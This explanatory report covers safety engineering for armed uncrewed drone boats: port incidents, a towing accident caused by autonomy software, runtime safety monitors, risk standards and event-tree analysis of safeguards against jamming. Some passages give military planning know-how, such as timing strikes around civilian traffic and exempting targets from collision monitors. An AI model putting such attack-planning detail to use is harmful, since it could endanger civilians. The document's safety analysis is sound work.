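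The draft protocol would require such a call. The two countries' defence ministers discussed risks in the Black Sea by telephone on 28 October, but Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Romania discuss F-16, Patriot, HAWK ammunition supplies, joint drone production* doesn't mention a protocol. No report of a signature seems to have appeared by early December, so the protocol probably remains a draft. Ukraine also hasn't publicly confirmed that it has reprogrammed any boats.

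A warning to the navy then has to reach ships and people ashore. Romania's hydrographic office issued a notice to mariners about dangerous objects only after the explosion in the port. A notice that gives a single position soon goes out of date because the boat keeps drifting. If the boat's engine may still be running, the notice has to cover a whole area and the authorities have to keep updating it. On land, the first text alert went out at 11:21, almost an hour after the blast. The authorities cleared more than 1,300 people from beaches, according to *No one hurt in maritime drone explosion* (McGrath and Ghirda, 2026).

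Unclear responsibility for port security was another weak point. On 5 June, the Romanian Ministry of National Defence said in its *MoND specifications* that the civilian Romanian Naval Authority monitors sea traffic. Miruță later added that the army doesn't guard the port in peacetime. Romania has since begun to clarify who protects its civilian and military ports.

### Recovering a live boat

A call from the owner is valuable even after someone has found the boat, because disposal teams need to know how much explosive is aboard, what sets it off and whether a timer is running. Often only the owner can tell them. At Constanța, Romanian specialists were assessing the boat during the four hours before it exploded, and for most of that time Ukraine had not warned them about the timer.

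The Turkish authorities had more time at Ünye. Their specialists inspected the AEGIR-W a day after it came ashore, and the authorities then had it towed about 4 km out to sea and blown up. Towing moves the danger away from houses but exposes the crew of the towing vessel, so it makes sense only after specialists have judged that the warhead can withstand towing. The fishermen at Lefkada towed a drone boat into a marina with its engine running and without this check.

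Shooting at a stray boat from the air is quicker but less certain. On 20 August Romania sent two F-16 fighters to save time. The pilots fired three bursts and reported the target destroyed. A ship then found a drone in the water, and for a while officials believed there had been two. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Updated Press Information* confirmed that aircraft data showed it was the same drone, damaged but afloat, and that it still carried its explosive charge. A disposal team had to deal with it, so an air strike doesn't remove the need to send a ship.

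In July 2026, Romania, Bulgaria and Türkiye agreed that their joint force for clearing drifting mines would also protect critical infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Romania destroys drones drifting near major offshore gas project*. Weather still limits what any such force can do. In November, rough seas sent two Romanian disposal teams back to shore before they could examine aerial drones that a French aircraft had spotted adrift, according to Mediafax's *Intervenție a scafandrilor militari pentru dronele din Mangalia și Sfântu Gheorghe*. The drones stayed in the water until the sea calmed enough for the teams to try again.

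## Software faults and independent safety controls

At 3:28 p.m. on 23 June 2025, an uncrewed boat in a California harbour capsized the support boat that was towing it and threw the captain into the water. The uncrewed boat's communications were working, and it had received a message that someone on the dock sent by mistake.

### The towing accident

The fullest account of the accident is in Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book about the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints the passage. The accident happened about a mile from the naval base at Port Hueneme, during a test of autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril. The boats were 16-foot GARCs from BlackSea Technologies. Support boats were towing them out to sea, with the GARCs' engines in neutral and autonomous mode off.

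In an episode that lasted three minutes, one GARC with L3Harris software suddenly lurched forward while roped to a towboat. Its autonomous mode had come on, with a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object. The GARC sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. It then turned back and headed for the towboat at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his own vessel between the GARC and the man in the water, and a third crew pulled the man out without serious injury.

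| Barrier | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Rule against autonomous mode until the boats were well out to sea | Evidently nothing in the software enforced it inside the harbour |
| Software lock on autonomous mode | One mistaken remote message released it |
| Engine in neutral | A command could still set the boat moving |
| Rule to stay 80 metres from other objects | It made no exception for a towboat on a rope |
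| Intervention by the towboat's captain | He had no way to take control of the GARC |

The message that Manson calls a "fat-finger mistake" explains only part of the accident. Releasing the lock should only have made autonomous mode possible, and something still had to turn it on. In its statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said that an "inadvertent command" turned the engine on, and mentioned neither a lock nor a mode. Either one message both released the lock and turned on autonomous mode, or there was a second fault. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software, which makes a second fault more likely.

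Afterwards, the GARCs got a prominent display of the current mode and a physical button that blocks accidental commands of this kind. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons. No published account mentions a change to the 80-metre rule.

### The collision in July

A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the stalled boat appeared to be a Corsair and the other a GARC.

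One boat stopped unexpectedly, and the other failed to avoid a stationary object. Reuters' source blamed the same mixture of software failures and human error as in June, but nobody has said publicly why the second boat kept going, or whether a person or its software was steering. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The pause is weak evidence that L3Harris was at fault in July, because Reuters did not report which company's software either boat was running.

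According to Manson, the drone programme's managers were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. A year later, three Corsairs carried explosives into an Iranian naval base. It is not publicly known whether anyone had fixed the fault behind the July stall.

### Modes, commands and cut-offs

The Department of Defense had already covered most of these problems in its 2021 guide to uncrewed-system safety. The guide recommends that a system start up with its propulsion off and its weapons disabled. It should normally be in a verified safe state before it changes mode, and it should reject any command that isn't valid in its current mode. A GARC with a "towed" mode that excluded autonomous driving would have rejected the message from the dock.

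Having few modes helps because engineers have to check every possible switch between them. Four modes allow 12 switches (4 × 3), and eight allow 56.

The guide also says that operators should know when autonomous functions are in use, and that controls and displays should be common across systems. In June, however, the towboat captain needed to know this most, so the display has to be visible from outside the autonomous boat.

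Releasing a lock on autonomous mode should require two messages, as firing a weapon does. Two clicks on one screen are poor protection because an operator who has selected the wrong boat will probably confirm it. It would be safer for someone else to take the second action, such as a towboat captain confirming that the rope is off.

The guide also suggests requiring two actions to activate a kill switch, but one should be enough in a harbour, as with an abort at sea.

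A physical cut-off interrupts the engine's fuel or electrical power without relying on the software. Many small motorboats have a cord that stops the engine if the driver falls overboard, and a similar cord could run from a towed drone to the towboat. Once the drone is far out at sea, nobody can reach a switch on its hull, and stopping the engine there leaves the drone adrift.

Software also needs a safe response when its data makes no sense. In June, the boat was already breaking the 80-metre rule when autonomous mode came on, and because it was attached to a rope, it could not manoeuvre to comply. Checking the boat's own limits before changing modes would have kept autonomous mode off. When two sensors disagree about the distance to an obstacle, the boat should use the shorter distance and slow down. The guide also recommends storing safety data in more than one area of memory and comparing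 the copies before use.

A boat that stops after a software fault can endanger other vessels, as it can after a lost link. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, described a Navy attempt to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025. Boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and idled, becoming a potential hazard. Crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

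According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for safety-critical engineering, European and American aviation regulators have published guidance on software that learns from data, and a joint industry standard is in preparation. Both the guidance and the standard would subject such software to independent verification.

### How a safety monitor works

Locks and switches mainly guard against mistaken commands from people. The main software can also produce a dangerous command by itself, and it is usually too complex for engineers to check every case, so they add a safety monitor and a backup controller simple enough to verify. *GURU* credits this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, to the computer scientist Sha in 2001.

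*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes the basic cycle. The monitor predicts the result of each command and passes the command on unchanged if that result is safe. Otherwise the backup's command goes through. "Safe" has to mean that the boat can still escape, not just that it hasn't hit anything yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives one way to check this:

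1. The main controller proposes a command, such as "hold this course and speed".
2. The monitor predicts the boat's state one step later, including its position, heading and speed.
3. From that state, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre, such as a hard turn followed by a slow circle.
4. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends somewhere the boat can remain safely, the main controller's command goes through.
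5. If not, the backup controller takes over.

In symbols, the monitor accepts the command if:

x₀, x₁, …, x₍N−1₎ are all in A, and x₍N₎ is in B

Here x₀ is the predicted state after the proposed command, and the later states follow from the backup manoeuvre. A is the set of allowed states. B is a smaller set inside A where the backup can keep the boat indefinitely.

Suppose a boat travelling at 18 metres per second (35 knots) is heading for a moored barge, the monitor runs every half second, and a hard turn needs 60 metres. At 100 metres, the proposed command would bring the boat to 91 metres, which leaves room to turn, so the monitor accepts it. At 65 metres, the command would bring the boat to 56 metres, which is too close to turn, so the backup takes over immediately and completes the turn with 5 metres to spare. A monitor that checked only for a collision in the next half second would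 not react until the boat was 9 metres away.

*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a more drastic safety control for autonomous ships. A backup processor monitors the main one and cuts its power if it stops sending data on time or issues a dangerous command. The backup then steers to the nearest safe point and notifies the control station. It may later restore power and hand back control, but on an armed boat a person should approve that step, because the fault may return.

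### What can be proved

If the boat starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre works, and the predictions are correct, it can never leave the allowed set. This is because at every step, either the new command keeps a backup manoeuvre available or the boat carries out the one it has already checked. This holds however badly the main software behaves, so engineers don't have to prove anything about it.

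The proof can be quite exact for a simple model of a boat. Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, model one that travels at a constant 5 metres per second and turns at up to 0.5 radians per second. Its tightest turn has a radius of 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 metres. The room it needs to avoid a fixed, straight boundary is:

room = r × (1 − cos β)

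where r is the turning radius and β is the angle the boat must turn to run parallel to the boundary. A head-on approach (90 degrees) needs 10 metres, but an approach at 30 degrees needs only 1.3 metres, plus 1 metre in each case for the size of the boat. Trende and Ögren prove that the boat can stay clear forever if either a left or a right turn has enough room, and that otherwise no steering can save it. They extend the proof to a boundary moving at constant velocity, provided it doesn't approach faster than the boat can travel. A 20-knot ferry bearing down on this 10-knot boat would break that condition.

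All such proofs depend on the model and the sensors. *Symbolic Control for Autonomous Docking of Marine Surface Vessels* (2025) explicitly assumes that the controls can produce any commanded velocity and that the model covers everything the real vessel might do. The first assumption is doubtful on a real boat. In sea trials, Trende and Ögren's boat happened to err on the safe side, keeping further from obstacles than it had in simulation, probably because its controls responded slightly unevenly to steering commands.

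The MIT filter in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* also needs every neighbouring vessel's position, top speed and maximum rate of turn, so it does not protect a fishing boat that the sensors miss. When no safe command exists, the filter relaxes its limit as little as possible, which is sensible but means the guarantee no longer applies.

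### Trials on boats

The MIT researchers simulated 100,000 encounters for each of three versions of the software. They counted an approach within 10 metres as a near miss and one within 3 metres as a collision:

| Software in use | Collisions | Near misses | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations only | 34 | 929 | 3.6% |
| Safety filter only | 0 | 174 | 25% |
| Both | 0 | 13 | 5.4% |

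The filter eliminated the collisions but worked best with software that already navigated sensibly. Three uncrewed boats and one crewed boat then repeatedly crossed a 64-metre circle for about an hour. The crewed boat's driver deliberately ignored the collision rules at times. The uncrewed boats avoided one another and the crewed boat. Their nominal speeds were only 1 to 2 metres per second, while an attack boat at 35 knots travels at 18 metres per second.

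Trende and Ögren's hydrofoil, travelling at 5 metres per second, avoided one stationary obstacle and one moving at 1 metre per second. *Symbolic Control for Autonomous Docking of Marine Surface Vessels* reports ten successful dockings by a scale model in a laboratory. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the monitor kept a ground vehicle within 1 metre of its intended path in three runs, with about one brief takeover per run.

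Other filters have failed even in simulation. The one in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) did not prevent a collision in 3 of 300 runs. It also held the boat back in some places where a safe route existed. In Trende and Ögren's simulations, a boat using a competing filter hit slower-moving obstacles a few times, although the filter's settings came from its designers' own paper.

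The successful trials are good evidence that the method works on real, slow boats with good information about their surroundings, but little evidence that it would work on a boat travelling at 35 knots through jamming.

### A boat that is meant to collide

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most monitors of this kind check for collisions or whether a manoeuvre is possible, but not whether the vehicle will respect wider mission limits such as restricted regions. This is a serious gap for a one-way attack vessel, which is meant to collide with its target, because an ordinary collision monitor would turn it away.

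Switching the monitor off for the final approach would create a new version of the lock that failed in June. If somebody released this new lock too early, the boat would cross a busy harbour with no protection against hitting a ferry. It would be safer to exempt only the selected target, and only inside the attack fence and before the permission to attack expires. The monitor would still protect everything else. It should check these conditions itself and, if any fails, turn the boat away and keep the warhead safe.

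For an autonomous function that a person can't supervise, the 2021 guide similarly recommends independent checks on how long the function runs, where it operates and how it can move the vehicle. The model it cites is ASTM F3269-17, an uncrewed-aircraft standard that combines a safety monitor with simple recovery controls.

### Software from several companies

The GARC in the towing accident combined a BlackSea boat with L3Harris software. L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake was not its employee, and that its software had proven able to control products from different manufacturers. Even if both statements are true, the combination could still be unsafe. The boat's maker may assume the autonomy software will never engage the engine under tow, while the software company assumes the boat will block the command.

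The Department of Defense warns that an autonomy kit added to an existing vehicle may not detect the vehicle's own faults. In another of its examples, removing a drone's remote-control function also removes the check on all incoming messages, and a corrupted message then makes the software unstable.

The number of combinations of boat and autonomy package grows quickly. If a navy has two types of boat and two autonomy packages, each in three versions, it has 6 × 6 = 36 combinations to assess. Testing each product separately would take 12 assessments but would miss faults that appear only when a boat and a package work together.

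Reusing proven software can also be dangerous. The guide's main example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed about 40 seconds after launch in 1996. Its navigation unit included a module from Ariane 4 that had no purpose in flight. The module failed when converting a number above 32,767 into a format that can't hold values that large. The unit then sent a diagnostic message, which the flight computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limit. The backup navigation unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way.

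Updates raise the same problem, so the guide recommends assessing every upgrade within the whole system. Earlier validation doesn't cover new behaviour that software learns during a mission, so that behaviour must not affect safety functions until engineers have validated it. A navy could also update a few boats first so that a new fault doesn't reach the entire fleet at once, but the other boats would then keep their old faults, including security holes, for longer.

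### When the monitor isn't independent

A separate safety monitor may fail together with the software it checks. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that the Simplex arrangement doesn't establish independence by itself. Engineers also have to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communications, timing and memory.

In one failure described in the 2021 guide, ordinary code on a research aircraft overwrote safety data in shared memory and crashed the flight control computer. This happened on the ground, the day before a flight. The guide recommends separating safety software from the rest, for example by running it on another processor.

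The monitor, like a self-destruct timer, needs its own battery so that flooding can't disable it along with the main computer. The warhead should also become safe if the monitor's signal is lost.

Position data is harder to separate between the safety monitor and the main software. If both use the same satellite receiver, the monitor will accept the same false position and approve the same wrong course. A separate inertial sensor would help, but only until drift makes its position estimate too inaccurate.

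Running identical software on two processors protects against a broken chip but not against a programming error. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where the main common-cause concern is a fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. This raises costs, and it doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification if the teams producing the designs all follow it. If the specification for the GARC had required a separate monitor to enforce the 80-metre rule, but still hadn't mentioned towing, the monitor would also have tried to drive the boat away from the towboat.

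## Estimating the risk of a mission

Even after an attack boat has been fitted with safeguards, somebody has to estimate the remaining risk of a particular mission and decide whether to accept it before launch. Analysts first list the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident, and then rank them by severity and probability. The example hazard used in this section is an armed boat entering a neutral port, as happened at Constanța in June 2026.

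### Broken parts and harmful interactions

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. Analysts go through the boat component by component, ask how each one could fail, and work out what the failure would do. For the neutral port, part of the result might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Gives a wrong position without warning | Boat steers for the wrong harbour | Compare with inertial navigation |
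| Rudder | Jams to one side | Boat veers towards the coast | Cut the engine |
| Radio receiver | Stops working | Boat can't receive a recall | Add a link of another type |
| Warhead's disabling mechanism | Sticks | Boat arrives with a live warhead | Add a second mechanism with its own battery |

Many engineers then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. The product can mislead, because a rare but lethal failure might score 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, the same as a common minor one at 4 × 5 × 5.

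A bigger weakness is that FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, but some accidents happen without any part failing. In the 2025 towing accident at Port Hueneme, a boat was roped to another when its rule to stay 80 metres from other objects apparently worked as written.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the accident instead. Analysts define the loss they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls the boat and what information comes back. They then take each control action and ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or late, or to continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for reasons why that might happen. For the same port:

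| Control action | When it is dangerous | How it could happen with every part working |
|---|---|---|
| Return after losing contact | The way home passes the port | Planners checked only the outward route |
| Turn away from traffic | The turn leads into the harbour | Collision avoidance overrides the geofence |
| Disable the warhead | It happens too late | Brief moments of contact keep restarting the timer |
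| Update the geofence | Only some software receives the update | The safety monitor still uses the old boundary |

An FMEA could easily miss all four hazards. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes et al., 2021) describes a similar hazard in air and missile defence, where an AI system chooses the wrong action because another AI system disagrees with it.

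System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) doesn't produce probabilities, and analysts will miss the hazards of any controller they leave out of its diagram. It works best together with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), with STPA supplying the scenarios and FMEA identifying the failures whose rates need estimating. For a boat that combines several companies' software, STPA should come first.

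### An expert study of large underwater vehicles

A third approach is to gather experts and prompt them with guide words. A German team did this in 2023 for a generic large UUV. For each part of the vehicle, the experts discussed how its function could go wrong and rated the severity and probability of the consequences. In *By-Design Risk Mitigation for Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles (UUVs)*, Ritz, Loewe and colleagues then looked for remedies, using the example of a vehicle that inspects offshore wind turbines under an operator's supervision.

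The mechanical and energy systems already had acceptable risks or needed only minor changes, because engineers have long experience with hulls, motors and batteries. The team rated the risk from cyber threats much higher. It grouped these threats into data leaks, disrupted operation and hijacking, and noted that no incident statistics exist for such new vehicles.

Ritz and colleagues recommend backups of a different design, as the nuclear industry does, ideally from another development team. They also warn that extra equipment adds complexity, which can make the vehicle less reliable, so the new design needs its own risk assessment.

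The vehicle carried no weapon, and the team acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. They also depend heavily on the scale. In the team's example of a past accident, the German submarine U27 hit the Oseberg B oil platform off Norway in 1988, and repairs cost about €16.5 million in today's money. Ritz and colleagues suggest classing the severity as low because nobody was hurt and there was no environmental damage, but a loss of that size is catastrophic under the American military scale.

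### The scales in MIL-STD-882E

That scale comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). Analysts give each hazard a severity and a probability, and a matrix converts the pair into a risk level:

| Severity | Frequent (10% or more) | Probable (1% to 10%) | Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | Remote (1 in a million to 0.1%) | Improbable (below 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
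| Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical: permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
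| Negligible: anything less | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Environmental damage also counts towards severity. A further probability level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists, and training or warnings cannot reduce a hazard's probability to this level.

The percentages are optional examples, and they are meaningless until the analyst specifies what they are percentages of. A 0.1% chance per mission is very different from a 0.1% chance over a boat's lifetime. The bands also have an unscientific origin. According to conference slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee set them, and the one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it seemed too low to approach.

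The broad categories can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one mission has a 1 in 500 chance of killing one fisherman, and another has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 300 people on a ferry. The first is catastrophic and occasional, so it rates High. The second is catastrophic and remote, so it rates only Serious, although its expected death toll is 75 times greater (0.15 against 0.002). For an explosive boat near a port, analysts should therefore report the possible number of deaths as well as the category.

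The Defense Department amended the standard in September 2023 to cover harm to civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that a Pentagon action plan had called for safety reviews to consider features such as making a weapon safe and aborting after launch. She lists more modest changes, which define civilian harm and add civilian protection to the examples of requirements that a programme should identify, but do not alter the matrix.

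A larger revision of the standard may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the Pentagon approved a revision. 882F does not seem to have appeared yet, since a Department of the Air Force safety instruction dated 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still refers to 882E.

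### Which remedies come first

The standard ranks remedies from most to least effective. For the neutral port, they might be:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design, such as a weapon that can't reach the port.
2. Change the design to reduce the risk, for example with a smaller warhead.
3. Add engineered safeguards, such as a geofence and a mechanism that disables the warhead.
4. Add warnings, such as an alarm when the boat leaves its route.
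5. Rely on procedures, training, signs and protective equipment.

The Defense Department advises against relying on the last group alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Limiting fuel is an underrated way to reduce the risk. A boat with enough fuel for 150 nautical miles can't motor to a port 200 miles away, however badly its software fails, though it might drift there.

### How the standard treats software

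Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so past failures are a poor guide to how often a new program will fail. Defense Department analysts therefore combine the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has, rather than relying on a failure probability for each software function. The levels of control range from full control, with no chance for anyone to intervene, to no effect on safety. The result determines how much checking the software needs.

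Software needs the strictest treatment if it controls something that could kill and either nothing can intervene or only independent safety mechanisms can. Engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If they skip any of this, the programme must record a High risk. An attack boat's steering software would very probably need this treatment whether or not an operator was watching.

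After the checks, analysts can rate a software fault by counting the independent barriers that remain. In the standard's example criteria, a fault that could lead to a catastrophe is High risk with no barriers left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. Barriers that a single jammer can disable together should count as one.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) requires an official to accept the known risks before the system exposes people to them. The programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks must be accepted by an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and High risks by the service's top acquisition official. A user representative must also agree to Serious and High risks.

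In May 2026 the Navy was replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who have wider authority, according to Seapower's *Navy Advances Acquisition Reform Strategy, Appoints Three New Portfolio Acquisition Executives*. If the new executives inherit the power to accept Serious risks, the people who accept those risks will also be responsible for delivering weapons faster.

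Nobody in this arrangement represents the dockworkers in a neutral port. The officials' acceptance of the risk also holds only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment, according to another set of NDIA slides. Approval to test a boat on an empty range therefore shouldn't cover an attack through the Strait of Hormuz. The commander of that attack has to check whether the mission's conditions match those the officials accepted.

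### What civilian methods leave out

Civilian regulators have a more recent method for autonomous and remotely controlled ships, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which the European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) divides the method into 19 steps in five parts. Analysts describe what the automation does, look for unsafe conditions, assess the safeguards, rate the risk and choose further controls.

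RBAT rates risk by combining the severity of the worst outcome, the ship's exposure to the conditions that make that outcome possible, and the effectiveness of the safeguards. It does not require an estimate of how often software fails. For the attack boat, exposure could be the share of the mission it spends within reach of the port. If the boat spends two hours of a 20-hour mission there, rerouting it to cut that time to half an hour would reduce exposure by three-quarters without changing the software.

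Analysts using RBAT also check whether safeguards are independent and what happens when two ships under one supervisor enter demanding phases at once. Navies could benefit from adopting both checks.

Besides collisions, a strike mission carries the risks that the boat attacks the wrong ship, that its explosion kills people near the right one, and that a live warhead remains after a miss. An enemy is also trying to make the mission fail. Some civilian rules explicitly exclude the weapon. Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017), for example, excludes risks from cargo and mission-specific equipment, and on an attack boat that equipment includes the warhead.

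### An event tree for the neutral port

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows each safeguard in turn. Suppose a navigation fault has put an armed boat on course for a neutral port. The geofence can stop it, the operator can recall it, and an automatic mechanism can disable the warhead when the boat leaves its permitted area. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time, an invented figure:

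| Geofence | Recall | Warhead mechanism | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Boat stays out | 90% |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | Boat turns back | 9% |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Boat enters with a disabled warhead | 0.9% |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Boat enters with a live warhead | 0.1% |

The last figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. This calculation is valid only if every safeguard has time to act and one failure doesn't make another more likely.

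The second assumption is doubtful because of common-cause failures such as jamming. Suppose one-fifth of each safeguard's failure probability comes from jamming, which disables all three whenever it occurs. Jamming then accounts for 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases. In the other 98%, each safeguard fails independently with a probability of 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8.2%. The chance that all three fail is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

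That is about 2%, or 20 times the first estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so the usual improvements barely help:

| Design | Chance that a live boat enters the port |
|---|---|
| Three fully independent safeguards | 0.10% |
| One-fifth of each failure probability shared | 2.05% |
| Same, with each safeguard's separate failures halved | 2.01% |
| Same, with a fourth safeguard that jamming also disables | 2.00% |
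| Same three, but jamming can't affect the warhead mechanism | 0.27% |

Protecting one existing safeguard from jamming reduces risk far more than adding another that jamming can also defeat. For example, a simple timer could disable the warhead without a communications link or a position fix.

These figures apply only after the navigation fault has happened. If the fault happens on one mission in 100, a live boat enters the port on one mission in 100,000 with independent safeguards, and on about one in 4,900 with the shared cause. Both probabilities are "remote" in MIL-STD-882E, so both risks rate Serious. But a navy that runs 1,000 such missions a year would, on average, have a live boat enter a neutral port once a century with independent safeguards, and once every five years with the shared cause.

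### Updating the estimate on the day

The planning estimate describes an average mission, and the commander has to adjust it for the actual one. Suppose the 2% chance of jamming was the average, and a detector now raises an alarm. The detector catches 90% of real jamming and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule:

P(jamming | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

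Most such alarms are false, but the chance that all three safeguards fail has still risen from 2% to about 27%. If the commander had treated the safeguards as independent, the alarm would not have changed the estimate.

Traffic changes both the chance of hitting something and the number of people who could die. If a ferry is due at the port at 18:00, that is a good reason to attack later, for example at 21:00. Weather can raise or lower the risk. An onshore wind pushes a stopped boat towards the harbour. Rough seas make a moving boat harder to steer, but they may also keep fishing boats in port. The commander should therefore update each branch of the tree separately instead of adding a penalty for bad weather.

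Software can do some of this during the voyage. The ship planner by Gezer and colleagues uses a Bayesian network, a model of how conditions affect the probability of each event and its severity. It turns each hazard into a score between 0 and 1, then combines them:

total = 1 − (1 − collision score) × (1 − grounding score)

Hazard scores of 0.2 and 0.3 combine to give 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. Gezer and colleagues point out that this formula assumes the hazards are independent, even though the hazards in their network share common causes. They also describe the probabilities as degrees of belief based on background knowledge, not counted frequencies.

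The target's value should not affect these probabilities. A valuable target may justify accepting more risk, but it doesn't make the boat less likely to go astray. Someone who has no stake in the attack should therefore estimate the risk before the commander weighs it against the target's value.

### Wrongful attacks and abandoned missions

Every safeguard that can stop a wrongful attack will sometimes stop a sound one. Let W be the cost of a wrongful attack and B the cost of wrongly abandoning a sound one. If p is the probability that this attack is wrongful, going ahead is the better choice only when:

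p < B / (B + W)

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as losing a sound one, the commander should abandon the attack once the probability p that it is wrongful exceeds 1%. Doubling the target's value raises this limit only to about 2%. In the earlier example, where an operator had to renew permission to attack, the navy lost about 19 sound attacks for each wrongful one it prevented, so renewal was worthwhile only if a wrongful attack was at least 19 times as bad.

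The harm from a false abort varies greatly. If the target is a pier and the boat returns, the navy may lose a day and some fuel. The same abort does much more harm if it alerts the harbour, destroys the boat, or lets a warship sail and sink a troopship. Frequent false aborts also tempt crews to switch a safeguard off. One risk that Cruz and colleagues identify is that people won't trust a computer to make decisions for them, and a system that keeps cancelling sound attacks will probably create that distrust.

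A favourable result from the formula doesn't by itself make an attack lawful. The formula can help a commander decide how much doubt to tolerate about a target that appears lawful, but no military advantage permits an attack on a ship the commander knows is a protected civilian vessel. The law also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

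### Can anyone trust the numbers?

The main objection to these estimates is that precise figures can make guesses look like measurements. The 2.05% figure came from two guesses, a failure rate of 10% and a shared fraction of one-fifth. If the true failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and the shared fraction anywhere from 5% to 50%, the chance that a live boat enters the port ranges from about 0.3% to 10%.

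Tests can narrow the range of estimates for parts that engineers can try repeatedly, but few navies publish their results, and engineers can't test against jammers the enemy hasn't yet fielded. Estimates of the remaining risks have to rely on expert judgement. This is more useful when each expert gives a range and the reasons for it before hearing from the others, because a confident senior officer can easily sway the group towards one number.

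The Defense Department allows analysts without data to describe probabilities in words, such as "unlikely, but possible". This avoids false precision, but two officers may agree on the wording while one is thinking of 1 in 100 and the other of 1 in 100,000. They would notice the disagreement if they had to give numbers.

The calculation is also more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. Across the range of guesses above, protecting the warhead mechanism from jamming reduces the risk by a factor of about 2 to 20. A navy can act on that without knowing whether the original risk was 0.3% or 10%. But it can't use the calculation to assure a neutral port that the risk is 2%, especially since the tree includes only failures somebody thought of.

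## Testing whether the safeguards work

The 10% failure rate for each safeguard in the neutral port event tree was invented. To replace it with a measured one, a navy has to decide what counts as a failure, then run enough trials in difficult enough conditions.

### What to measure

| Safeguard | Outcome to measure | Conditions for the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and abort | Share of orders after which the weapon turns away within a set time, such as 15 seconds | Attack speed, every phase of the approach, clear and jammed links |
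| Geofence | Greatest distance travelled beyond the boundary | Full load, following sea, and correct, missing and false satellite positions |
| Lost-link behaviour | Share of losses of contact that lead to the planned response | Short, long and one-way losses, in harbour, in transit and on final approach |
| Target identification | Share of non-targets that the system wrongly selects | Realistic traffic, darkness, fog, and ships absent from the training data |
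| Warhead safety | Share of warheads still able to explode after an abort or a miss | After weeks of salt, heat and vibration, with main power on and off |
| All of them together | Share of sound attacks that the safeguards stop | The same software settings as in the other trials |

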